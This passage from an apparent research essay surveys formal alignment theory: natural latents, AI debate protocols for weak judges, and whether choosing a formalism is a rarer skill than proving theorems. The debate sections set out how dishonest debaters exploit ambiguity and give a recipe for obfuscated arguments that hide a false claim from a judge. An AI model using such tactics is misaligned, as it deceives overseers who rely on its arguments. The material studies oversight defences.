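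In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and their lengths are entropies. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect arrangements for the same questions approximately correspond to each other. In March 2026, participants in a research residency connected the two theories by showing that an approximate natural latent always yields an approximate condensation. They also showed that a condensation yields a natural latent for any group of parts that has almost no shared structure at a lower level, such as a flavour that only two boxes have in common.

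Condensation can't always arrange the notebooks perfectly. Suppose the three questions are whether one fair coin landed heads, whether a second did, and whether the two results match. Any two answers determine the third, but no two answers share any information. A shared notebook can therefore save text on one request only by making another request fetch more. Demski also notes that condensation ignores how much computation is needed. The theorem relies on the rule about fetching every tagged notebook, which Demski notes is artificial.

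Wentworth and Eisenstat also disagree about how objective concepts are. Eisenstat thinks that Wentworth's theory suggests a single correct way to represent the world, and he would rather explain what different agents have in common without assuming that one exists. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics does not yet achieve this aim, since it too singles out a correct set of latents whenever a perfect arrangement exists. But the concepts in condensation do depend on which questions people choose to ask.

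*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) moves further from fixed concepts. It starts with agents whose experiences overlap only partly, and it uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. It aims to explain why concepts split, merge and change their boundaries as people learn more, and why people who have never met often form similar ones. Astronomers' redefinition of "planet" is one such change, which a theorem about two agents who already agree on every prediction does not cover.

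### Evidence from people and machines

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the evidence for shared concepts was mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal features. But in one set of experiments on a mathematical task, networks with the same architecture learned different representations even when they saw the same data in the same order.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared how eight language models and groups of people understand fifteen emotions. It represented each model's understanding of an emotion as scores on 17 dimensions for a number of scenarios. The average distance between two models was 2.37, compared with 4.14 between two groups of people. The distance between models rose to 3.76 when the researchers added random errors to the models' scores to match those in the human data. On a second measure, based only on how the scores ranked the scenarios, the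 models agreed with each other more than the people did for every emotion.

This shows that the models converged, but not that they converged on human concepts. If models agree with one another more than people do, their concepts may be tidier than ours. The models may also agree because they learned from much the same text, whereas the hypothesis is about minds that learn from the same world. The study did not measure mediation or redundancy.

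Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested a more direct test using images of handwritten digits. A program would search for the smallest latent variable that makes the pixels of an image independent of one another. If the theory is right, this variable should be something like the digit's value and the handwriting style. They warned that the calculation might be infeasible and that the result might be hard to interpret. By then, Wentworth had tried to find natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells on a grid, and basically failed. His search for "local" abstractions in a network that generates images had worked quite well. He has since said that anyone trying to apply natural latents directly to language models is probably deeply confused, and that he wants to work out the theory of agents first.

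## Debate: a formalism borrowed from complexity theory

The researchers who proposed AI debate borrowed a formalism from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, so the first theorem about debate has a two-sentence proof. The two conditions that define a natural latent, by contrast, took four years to find.

Debate rests on the intuition that a weak judge can supervise much stronger systems if two of them argue and expose each other's errors. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and another, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of any of this, but can judge the last point. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018)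 used this example and proposed training AI systems to win such debates before a human judge. Their central claim was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they thought only experiments could show where it holds.

### A judge with limited time

In their mathematical model, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. They assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

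Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies a solution for the judge to check, like a completed sudoku, the judge can settle problems in NP. If two systems debate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger than NP.

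One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Solving this directly could require searching a vast number of games, but two perfect players can settle it by playing one game while the judge only checks the rules and counts the score. The first player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on until the first player wins. According to a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written in this form. A debate already has this form, which completes the proof.

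### A million receipts in twenty turns

Suppose Alice claims that 1,048,576 receipts add up to £5,000,003, when the true total is £5,000,000. The judge has no time to add them up, so the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice gives a total for each half of the receipts. The judge checks that the two add up to her overall total.
2. Since the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names that half.
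3. Alice splits the half Bob named into two quarters and gives a total for each, and Bob again names a wrong one.
4. After twenty turns, one receipt is left. The judge reads it and sees that Alice's figure is wrong.

The judge has done twenty additions and read one receipt. If Alice's first total had been right, she could have told the truth at every turn, and Bob could not have won.

Bob needs to know which half is wrong. A debater who guessed at every turn would find a single wrong receipt among a million in only about one debate in a million. Bob can add up a million receipts himself, but Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the prime numbers below a large number. For a 100-digit number, the best algorithm they cite would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps.

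Irving and colleagues acknowledged the assumption of unlimited computing power and called their complexity results "analogies only". Later work has strengthened the theorem without removing the assumption. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read very little. If a calculation uses about a million logic gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob points to a wrong one. The judge then reads 23 bits, 20 for the gate's location and three for its output and two inputs.

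### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The 2018 paper tested debate only on images of handwritten digits. When two AI agents competed to reveal six pixels of an image to a classifier, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. In 2019, a team at OpenAI turned to debates between people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that they wanted non-experts to be able to get correct answers from experts. The debaters argued about physics problems, and the team chose judges who reasoned well but had got at least one easier physics question wrong.

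Dishonest debaters exploited the rules in many ways. For example, they made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The team's remedy for AI debaters was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no access to anything said afterward, so it cannot adapt its answer to the later debate.

The team found no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", which Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described in 2020. These are long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate, even though both know that the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for arguing for a false statement *F*:

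1. Pick a statement *A* that, as far as either debater can tell, is equally likely to be true or false.
2. Claim that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, it cannot imply the false statement *F*, and if *A* is false, the first claim is wrong.
3. Defend each claim in the same way, using a new statement that is equally likely to be true or false. There are now four claims, and still only one is false.

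After ten rounds, one claim in 1,024 is false. An honest opponent can say only that each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. The judge could tell the two cases apart only by checking a large share of the claims, because almost all of them are correct in both.

The 2018 theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the false claim, but it doesn't apply to debaters who can run out of time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between polynomial-time debaters can establish only what lies in a smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions whose entire proof a debater could write out for a checker. The original hope was that debate could verify arguments far too long to write out this way.

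Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might be beyond any real debater. The exercises with people suggested that this problem was not rare, since the team believed it could construct arguments with hard-to-find flaws for every physics question it had studied. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

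### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changed the definition of a successful debate to require that the honest debater can win using only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This turned the claim that lying is harder than telling the truth into a requirement that a protocol has to meet.

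They also modelled human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Suppose a procedure of *T* steps, some of which require human judgement, would settle a question. They proved that a debate with cross-examination can settle it too, with the honest debater doing only a little more work than the procedure requires. The judge consults a person a fixed number of times, however large *T* is. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

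People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second theorem treats their answers as random. It depends on *K*, the procedure's sensitivity to those answers. If the chance of a "yes" to each question changes by at most 1 percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" changes by at most *K* points. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so for a procedure of a million steps, the theorem saves work only if *K* is well below 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the theorem's proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

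The theorems assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and they require Alice to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument in this form can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Avoiding this means splitting the argument into parts and exploring only some of them, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

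### Betting on where the error is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can only guess, so she will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by 0.1. If she hides another flaw in the same way at the next level, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of the error she identifies, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

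The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice is honest, can answer all her own subclaims and has a "stable" argument, her expected reward is at least a certain amount whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that needs only moderately more computation than hers and limits her average reward to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly.

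An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being reversed, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being reversed. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies find a drug works, because 40 of 60 do. Reversing ten of the 40 removes the majority. If we choose those ten at random, each of the 40 has a 1/4 chance of being reversed and the conclusion is always reversed, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 60 steps that must all be correct, reversing any one of them reverses the conclusion. If we choose that step at random, each has only a 1/60 chance of being reversed, so ρ is 60.

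An honest prover with only unstable arguments may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, because the protocol cannot distinguish unstable true arguments from unstable false ones. But it makes the method poorly suited to long mathematical proofs, for which they suggest Lean. The method also works only with a few subclaims at a time, because ten subclaims multiply Bob's computation by about a billion. The guarantee holds on average over many questions rather than for each one.

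The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Both definitions fit the intuition that a good argument should survive small errors in its parts, so choosing between them took mathematical maturity as well as a sense of what matters. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the revised paper.

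### How much debate can save

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice says which subclaims are true. If her argument is less stable than the rules allow, Bob points this out and she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

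Suppose Alice falsely claims that a majority of the 60 studies support the drug, and lists 40 that she says do. At least ten of the 40 must not support it, so a study picked at random from her list has at least a one-in-four chance of being one of them. If the debate has five levels with ρ = 4, Bob exposes a false answer in at least one of every 4⁵ = 1,024 debates on average. About 5,000 debates would expose it with more than 99% probability, whereas checking everything would take 60⁵, or about 778 million, judgements. Unlike the 2025 guarantee, this guarantee holds for every question, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does.

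Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on such an argument. With the receipts, this limit is severe. Each total depends on both halves, so ρ is 2 at each of the twenty levels, which gives 2²⁰, the number of receipts. If Bob cannot work out which half is wrong, debate takes no less work than reading them all.

Barnes and Christiano had reached much the same conclusion from their exercises with people. They suspected that debate could be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. Six years later, this had become a theorem, with "many" measured exactly by fractional block sensitivity. That measure already existed in complexity theory, which is some evidence that the corrected definition of stability is not ad hoc.

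Stability may even make the second debater unnecessary. Complexity theorists have long known that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. That proof needs an exact mathematical description of the calculation. Nobody has one for human judgement, which is one reason researchers turned to debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) showed that one prover is enough if the result would stay the same even when a small share of the human answers changed. If that share is 1%, the judge needs on the order of 100 human answers. Chen and colleagues prefer this approach because debate relies on two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful.

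### What the borrowed model left out

Borrowing a formalism immediately gave debate a theorem and a precise list of assumptions that others could change one at a time. It also brought in assumptions suited to a different purpose. Complexity theorists often give provers unlimited computing power because they want to know what a weak judge can verify, not how much computation it takes to produce a proof. For AI systems, that amount is crucial. People with limited time ran into this problem when they tried to debate, and more work on the 2018 proof would not have shown how much the assumption mattered.

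The borrowed model also leaves out learning, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Debate is a way of training AI systems, but the debaters in the borrowed model already know how the judge will decide. In Lechner and colleagues' model, debaters have to work this out from one verdict per question. In some cases, competing debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

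Wrong verdicts from the judge can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. For any number *d* above 1, there are problems on which cooperating debaters can limit themselves to *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but *k* wrong verdicts can force them to make on the order of *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the correct answer after each guess, being shown a wrong answer instead adds only about one mistake in the long run. The exercises at OpenAI were unlikely to reveal this problem, because the debaters were experts who already knew the physics and did not have to learn it from the verdicts.

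## Whether choosing a formalism is a separate and rarer skill

Power-seeking, shutdown, shared concepts and debate all began as informal ideas. Researchers chose a different mathematical object to represent each one, and in every case someone later had to change part of that choice.

| Informal idea | Object chosen | Mathematics needed | What later changed | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
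| Capable agents seek power | Average attainable reward in an MDP, with an optimal agent | A swap of two rewards, and more for general environments | Any procedure that responds suitably to a change of goal replaced the optimal agent | Choice of model |
| A safe AI neither resists nor invites shutdown | Two utility functions and a compensation term | Three lines of algebra | A counterfactual replaced an average over the worlds without a button press | Definition |
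| A safe AI keeps its off-switch working | One of five ranked utilities | Inequalities between weighted sums | "Off" came to mean that the agent really is off | Definition |
| Different minds share concepts | Information that survives at infinite distance | Entropy and limits | Two conditions that can hold approximately in finite systems replaced the limit | Choice of model |
| Lying is harder than refuting a lie | A judge with limited time and debaters with unlimited computing power | A textbook theorem | The honest debater's computation became limited too | Choice of model |
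| A good argument survives small errors in its parts | Stability, defined with conditional probabilities | Research-level complexity theory | Each subclaim's own probability replaced the conditional one | Definition, which made the theorem false |

Most of this mathematics is within reach of an undergraduate, as Shimi predicted. In the first five rows, a theorem was about the wrong thing, or about less than its authors wanted. The main theorem itself failed only in the last row. The flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof about redundancy did not affect their main theorem.

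The table probably exaggerates how often the choice of model is to blame. Authors and reviewers can check a proof before publication, and the mistakes they catch don't appear in the published paper. A poor choice of model passes such checks, so it is more likely to be published.

Irving and colleagues borrowed their formalism, while Wentworth built his from standard parts, and both formalisms needed repair. Borrowing saved the work of writing definitions, but someone still had to judge whether the borrowed definitions fitted AI systems.

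Authors made most of the repairs themselves, often after someone else had found the fault. Soares, for example, found the fault in Wentworth's infinite systems. An exception is the stability of arguments, where outsiders both found and fixed the error. Small invented examples, such as the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, exposed some faults. Finding others required facts about the world, such as how neural networks learn or what happens when people with limited time try to debate.

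### What mathematics students practise

Barnett's guide, *How to become an AI safety researcher*, lists formalization among the skills that studying mathematics can help build. This surprised a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the guide appeared. In their experience, mathematics students receive ready-made formalizations and derive conclusions from them, which doesn't seem like much practice in coming up with good formalizations.

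Barnett replied that deriving conclusions is certainly part of studying mathematics, but said he had meant the step from an intuition to something one can write down. For example, a student of linear algebra might have an intuition about a property of a matrix and then have to show it mathematically. He thought Turner's work was a more relevant example, because its definition of power seemed to come from formalizing the properties that power ought to have. He also asked whether the commenter knew of other ways to develop this skill.

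The commenter replied that Barnett was describing two different activities. One is turning an informal idea of why a theorem should be true into a proof. The other is looking at some piece of reality and creating definitions that capture it. The commenter suspected that the two weren't similar enough for practice at the first to help with the second. They agreed that Turner's definition was a good example of formalization, but said it wasn't an example of studying mathematics. The only other way to learn that they could suggest was economic modelling, which they had not tried. The thread also included a proposal that someone compile exercises in formalizing intuitions, and another participant strongly seconded it.

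A small example supports the commenter. Suppose a student feels that a quarter turn of the plane leaves no direction unchanged. The turn sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*). If the direction stayed the same, (−*y*, *x*) would be a multiple λ of (*x*, *y*), so −*y* = λ*x* and *x* = λ*y*. Together these give *x* = −λ²*x*, which is possible only if *x* is 0, and then *y* is 0 too. This proves what the student felt, but the textbook had already defined points, turns and directions. Turner had to decide without a textbook whether power should be an average over goals or a count of reachable states.

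Two of Barnett's interviewees also recommended looking beyond mathematics. Dan Hendrycks valued philosophy as preparation for translating philosophical ideas into formal technical work. Ramana Kumar, whose doctoral research was on theorem proving and the formal verification of software, suggested looking for clues to a theory of agency in subjects such as economics, parts of psychology and the philosophy of science.

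In a discussion about bringing Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, into alignment research, a LessWrong commenter argued that mathematical thinking explores a known domain, whereas alignment needs people who can build mental models that predict what happens in new ones. They thought political forecasting in times of change might be a better measure of that ability, and would have been more excited about recruiting Tao if he had forecast as a hobby.

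### A theorem whose hard part was the definitions

That is a poor description of research mathematics, where people often have to create the domain before they can explore it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes what he considers his second-best result, Theorem 0.5 of a preprint on Garside theory, a specialized area of algebra. Its proof takes only a few pages. The preliminaries come from a dozen or so classical papers, with slightly more general axioms in place of the original ones. Bessis knew the theorem was true as soon as he thought of it, and writing down the exact statement was easy too.

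The hard part was sensing that "something like Theorem 0.5" ought to exist and finding the concepts that would make it easy to express. Two of the preprint's definitions mattered more than the theorem. The language they introduced ended up in a 700-page book, and Bessis made his reputation by using one of them to prove a classical conjecture. He calls the side of himself that proved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the side that wrote the definitions, which he considers a much better mathematician.

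Bessis is recalling his own work, and the proof was easy for someone with years of practice in group theory. He also started from axioms that other people had written, so he did not have to model something real. His account is good evidence that defining and proving can differ greatly in difficulty within one project, but weaker evidence that they draw on different abilities, since he was good at both.

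### Proofs that change definitions

In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary class studies Euler's formula for polyhedra, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher's proof starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. A pupil then proposes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

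The class does better to look for the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube than to make an ad hoc declaration that it is not a polyhedron. After someone removes a face from the outer surface, the inner surface is still closed, so the whole cannot be stretched flat. This suggests a more useful definition, covering only solids whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. That condition would be hard to find just by thinking about the word "polyhedron".

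On this view, definitions and proofs improve each other, so it is a mistake to ask which of them is the source of the difficulty. Peter Scholze, a 2018 Fields medalist, cares most about definitions but thinks it "impossible to find the right definitions by pure thought". In the same remark, which Bessis quotes, Scholze says that one has to find the problems where progress depends on isolating a new concept. Bessis agrees that building concepts and solving problems depend on each other. He argues that for most of the history of mathematics, proving a major conjecture was the best available sign that someone had had a new idea.

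Two of the alignment cases fit Lakatos's picture closely. Turner saw from his own proof that he could drop optimality, and the failure of a theorem led to the right definition of stability. But no proof led Turner to reconsider what reward does in training, because that question lay outside the mathematics. Lakatos's class never faces a question of this kind, because the polyhedra it studies are already mathematical objects.

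Lakatos's point is also about how a subject develops, so it doesn't settle whether one person needs every skill. In the dialogue, different pupils supply counterexamples, defend old definitions and improve the proof. Lloyd and Leslie likewise divided the work on mean crowding. Two skills can therefore depend on each other in every project even if the people working on it are better at one than the other.

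### Being clear without being formal

Alternatively, the difficult step may come before anyone chooses a formalism. Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, warned against treating conceptual alignment research as turning philosophy into mathematics, since "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". In the comments, he explained that a mathematical model looks so much more serious than the fuzzy intuition behind it that people forget the model is only a tool for clarifying the intuition. He thought most of the field's big insights had come from less formal thinking. Omohundro's argument about AI drives, for example, was in use for eight years before Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved anything about it.

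Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed with much of this. MIRI's main example of turning philosophy into mathematics was Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect. Bensinger said that Pearl had achieved deconfusion about causality, not "merely" formalized it. Shimi pointed out that even this success might not be final. Garrabrant's later theory of "finite factored sets" suggested that some of Pearl's assumptions were unwarranted.

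In a separate exchange with Shimi, another commenter defended formalization as a check on understanding. Someone who is no longer confused about a concept should be able to formalize it with little effort, so if they think they understand it but can't formalize it, that is a warning sign. The commenter compared this to testing your understanding of a property by writing a computer program that has it, even if the program is useless. A good line of research may therefore produce many formal models that look premature or unnecessary.

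Shimi called this an excellent summary and accepted that a completely deconfused concept should have a mathematical model. But he thinks deconfusion is always for some application, and that many applications don't require complete clarity. A program that detects deception needs an exact criterion, but a person can use the concept to spot a risk in a training plan without one.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give the warning sign. Failing to formalize an idea suggests that something is still unclear, but succeeding does not show that everything is clear. Shimi said during the exchange that of three well-known formal projects, Turner's on power, Garrabrant's on "Cartesian frames" (a way of modelling agents) and Wentworth's on abstraction, people considered only Wentworth's to have fully deconfused its concept, yet Wentworth later replaced that project's main definitions.

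If the commenter is right that formalizing is easy once the confusion is gone, choosing a formalism is mainly a matter of thinking clearly about the subject. *How I do research* similarly advises looking for the state of mind that makes the right equation obvious, rather than for the equation itself. Bessis's definitions had this effect, since everything after them followed easily. The shutdown models are harder to explain this way, because researchers who understood the intuition well gave it at least four formalisms, each capturing something the others missed. A clear idea can probably have several reasonable formalizations, and someone has to choose among them for a purpose, though these researchers may all have still been confused.

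### Whether the skills are separate

"Separate" could mean that the two skills involve different activities, and there is good evidence that they do. Deciding whether a model fits the world requires different knowledge from checking a proof, and a researcher who is careful about one can still make mistakes in the other.

It could also mean that being good at one does little to predict being good at the other. The cases are much weaker evidence for this because they include hardly anyone who lacks mathematical maturity. If a university admits only students who score above 90 in an entrance exam, the scores will do little to predict which of those students do best, even if the exam tests exactly the right ability. Similarly, alignment theorists may differ mainly in their choice of formalism because the field has already selected them for mathematics. Shimi reports that MIRI's work had led him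 and people he mentored to believe they needed an extremely high level of mathematics to contribute at all. Anyone with good judgement about models who gave up because of that belief is missing from the cases.

Choosing a formalism clearly requires some mathematical maturity. Nobody can choose a Markov decision process without knowing what one is, or see that a definition is trivial without working out its consequences. The cases suggest that beyond some level, more skill with proofs helps less, but they don't establish what that level is.

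### Whether choosing a formalism is rarer

Showing that this skill is rarer would require comparing how many people can choose a good formalism with how many can prove theorems about one. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. People who believe the claim rely on a few researchers' reputations, MIRI's remark about how hard it is to turn philosophy into mathematics, and stories such as the one about MIRI's workshops with mathematicians.

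Barnett's interviews do not settle the matter either. He did not test the eleven researchers' skills, and he warned that they were not a random sample and that survivorship bias could affect the results. A reader illustrated the problem by pointing out that nearly all the interviewees had at least started a PhD, compared with one in eight of the research staff at Redwood Research, five of eleven at MIRI and half at the Alignment Research Center. Even a random sample of eleven would be too small. If none of the eleven could choose a good formalism, the share among all researchers could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

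Hindsight makes the skill look rarer than it may be. Suppose 100 researchers each try to formalize an idea, and each has a 5% chance of success regardless of ability. About five will succeed, and afterward they will seem to have had unusual judgement. Repeated success is better evidence of skill. If all 100 try twice, the expected number who succeed both times by luck is only 0.25, so several such people would suggest real differences in skill, provided the attempts were independent. Turner's second model reused the counting argument of the first, so it hardly counts as a separate success.

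Good definitions may also be scarce because they earn little reward. Bessis says that mathematicians give the best jobs to those who prove the hardest theorems, while "definitions are worth zero points". People who could write good definitions may therefore spend their time on proofs. Bessis also found that his own most creative concept was essentially equivalent to a construction from another branch of mathematics. At least two groups had found the same idea, and until he noticed the connection, each discovery would have looked more exceptional than it was.

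Researchers could compare the two skills more directly by running an experiment with papers that participants have not read, each containing an informal idea, a definition and a theorem. For some papers, each participant would see only the idea and try to define it. For the others, they would see the definition and theorem and try to write the proof. If people who did well at one task did no better than average at the other, the skills would be separate in the stronger sense. If 60 of 200 participants could prove the typical theorem but only 10 could write a usable definition, choosing a formalism would be the rarer skill for problems like these. The participants would need to include people with little mathematical training and people who had left the field, or the experiment would have the same selection problem as the cases.

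Scoring the definitions would be the hardest part, since a good one might look nothing like the paper's. Judges could test each definition on examples that the participant had not seen. They could also show the formula to people who have not heard the informal idea and ask what it describes. This would apply the standard in Turner's *Math That Clicks* that the concept should "jump out of the math".

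A simpler study would follow every formalization project in a research programme, starting before anyone knows which will succeed. Five years later, the researchers could count the definitions that people other than their authors still use. This would include the failures that histories leave out. It would not fully separate judgement from luck, though, because if Scholze is right, success also depends on finding a problem that is ready for a new concept.

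## What is known about training the two skills

Proving theorems and choosing a formalism could be separate skills and still both be teachable. Education researchers have tested ways of teaching students to solve mathematical problems, and have studied why people who are good at algebra struggle to write an equation for a situation described in words. Some alignment programmes train people for theoretical research, but they pick applicants who are already good at mathematics, so it is hard to tell what the training adds.

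### Tao's three stages

Terence Tao divides mathematical education into three stages. In the "pre-rigorous" stage, which usually lasts until the first years of university, students learn from examples and informal explanations, and mostly calculate. In the "rigorous" stage, they learn to work with exact definitions and proofs, and get used to manipulating abstract objects without thinking much about what the objects mean. In the "post-rigorous" stage, they return to their intuitions, which they can now support with theory. According to *Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), a mathematician ideally reaches this last stage by the end of graduate school.

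A pre-rigorous student asked whether 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … has a finite total might notice that each new term covers half the remaining distance to 2. A rigorous student can prove that the first *n* terms add up to 2 − 1/2^(*n*−1), which gets as close to 2 as we like. A pre-rigorous student might also have the false intuition that a sum must have a finite total if its terms shrink towards zero. In 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the third and fourth terms add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four, the next eight and so on, so the total grows without limit. A post-rigorous mathematician uses the intuition about remaining distance freely but knows not to trust the one about shrinking terms.

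In *On requests for career advice*, Tao describes the ideal as a state in which every heuristic argument suggests a rigorous one, and vice versa. This is closer to proving something about a matrix than to formalizing a concept, as in Turner's search for a definition of power, because both arguments about the sum start from the same list of numbers. Tao also points out that undergraduates mostly learn polished theories that other people worked out decades or centuries ago, so they rarely see anyone choose a definition. One of his remedies is to take a standard result, remove one of its assumptions and find out what goes wrong, which at least teaches people why a definition has the parts it has.

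The stages describe how successful mathematicians develop, but they are not evidence that any particular course moves people from one stage to the next. *A Tale of Two Rigours* criticizes universities for mostly pairing students with mentors, such as PhD supervisors, and hoping that something "rubs off". It names two written attempts to teach the last stage, Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* and Donald Knuth's *Surreal Numbers*, but reports little sign that they have influenced the design of mathematics courses.

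### Teaching strategies for solving problems

Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, tested whether students improve when someone names the strategies behind the solutions they see. Seven science and mathematics students at the University of California, Berkeley, took a test of five hard problems, worked on 20 practice problems over two weeks, and then took a second test. All seven saw the same solutions and spent the same amount of time on them. Four students, chosen at random, were also told which of five strategies the solutions used, such as drawing a diagram or trying a similar problem with fewer variables. These four practised one strategy per session, while the other three got the problems in a mixed order.

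The four students who learned the strategies solved an average of 1 problem out of 5 before the training and 3.25 afterwards. The other three averaged 1.67 both times. Each of the four improved more than any of the other three, which would happen by chance once in 35 times.

One of the problems in the second test was to prove that, for positive numbers *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*,

(*p*² + 1)(*q*² + 1)(*r*² + 1)(*s*² + 1) / (*pqrs*) ≥ 16.

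The easy way is to start with one variable. Since (*x* − 1)² is never negative, *x*² + 1 is at least 2*x*, so (*x*² + 1)/*x* is at least 2, and four such factors multiply to at least 16. Three of the four trained students solved it. None of the others did, though one came close after working out the strategy from the practice problems.

In another problem, students had to find how many subsets a set of *n* elements has. Sets of one, two and three elements have 2, 4 and 8 subsets, which suggests 2ⁿ. All four trained students solved this. None of the other three tried small values of *n*, though they had seen four practice problems that used the same approach and could later recite some of them almost word for word.

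Seven students is a very small sample, and the test gave the trained group a good deal of help. They had a list of the strategies and were reminded to look at it every five minutes. One student who knew how to use the right strategy ignored the list and struggled with the algebra until the first reminder. Schoenfeld concluded that students need to learn when to use a strategy as well as how. Two of the five strategies, arguing by contradiction and setting subgoals, produced no clear benefit.

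There is also some evidence about writing proofs. Schoenfeld cites a 1970s study by Goldberg of students from outside mathematics who took a number theory course. Teaching them strategies explicitly seemed to improve their ability to construct proofs. Another 1970s study, by Smith, suggested that general strategies carry over to new problems less than one would hope.

Schoenfeld later developed a university course in problem solving. *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice* (Schoenfeld, 2013) calls it an "existence proof" that the right teaching can make students better at solving unfamiliar problems. Many of the course's strategies came from the mathematician George Pólya. Other mathematicians had found his books accurate, but the books had not helped students much. Schoenfeld decided that Pólya's advice was too broad. "Solve an easier related problem", for instance, covers at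 least a dozen different strategies, and students learned them better one at a time.

The course also tried to change what students believed about mathematics. Students who had only done short exercises came to think that every problem takes five minutes or less, so they gave up on problems they could have solved. This belief would be a serious handicap in formalization. Turner, for example, spent about a year unable to extend his results.

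Schoenfeld, however, chose the problems that the students solved. He lists this among the limits of his work, because outside the laboratory problems grow out of a situation, and people's goals often change as they work. His experiments are good evidence that at least part of mathematical maturity is trainable, but they provide almost no evidence about training people to decide what the problem should be.

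### Turning a description into an equation

Mathematical modelling is the closest well-studied skill to choosing a formalism. Teachers often describe it as a cycle in which students simplify a situation, represent it mathematically, calculate, interpret the answer, check it against the situation, and revise the model if necessary. This resembles the steps for formalizing an intuition, but modelling exercises usually specify which quantity matters.

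Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, describes a study of college students by John Clement, Jack Lochhead and Elliot Soloway. One problem was about a ferry that carries *L* people, with one child for every two adults. Children pay half price, and the students had to find the adult fare *P* that would bring in *D* dollars. Two-thirds of the passengers are adults, so the income is

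*P* × 2*L*/3 + (*P*/2) × *L*/3 = 5*PL*/6,

and the fare is 6*D*/(5*L*). To check this, take 60 passengers and a target of $500. The formula gives $10, and 40 adults at $10 plus 20 children at $5 do pay $500. Fewer than 5% of the students got the answer right.

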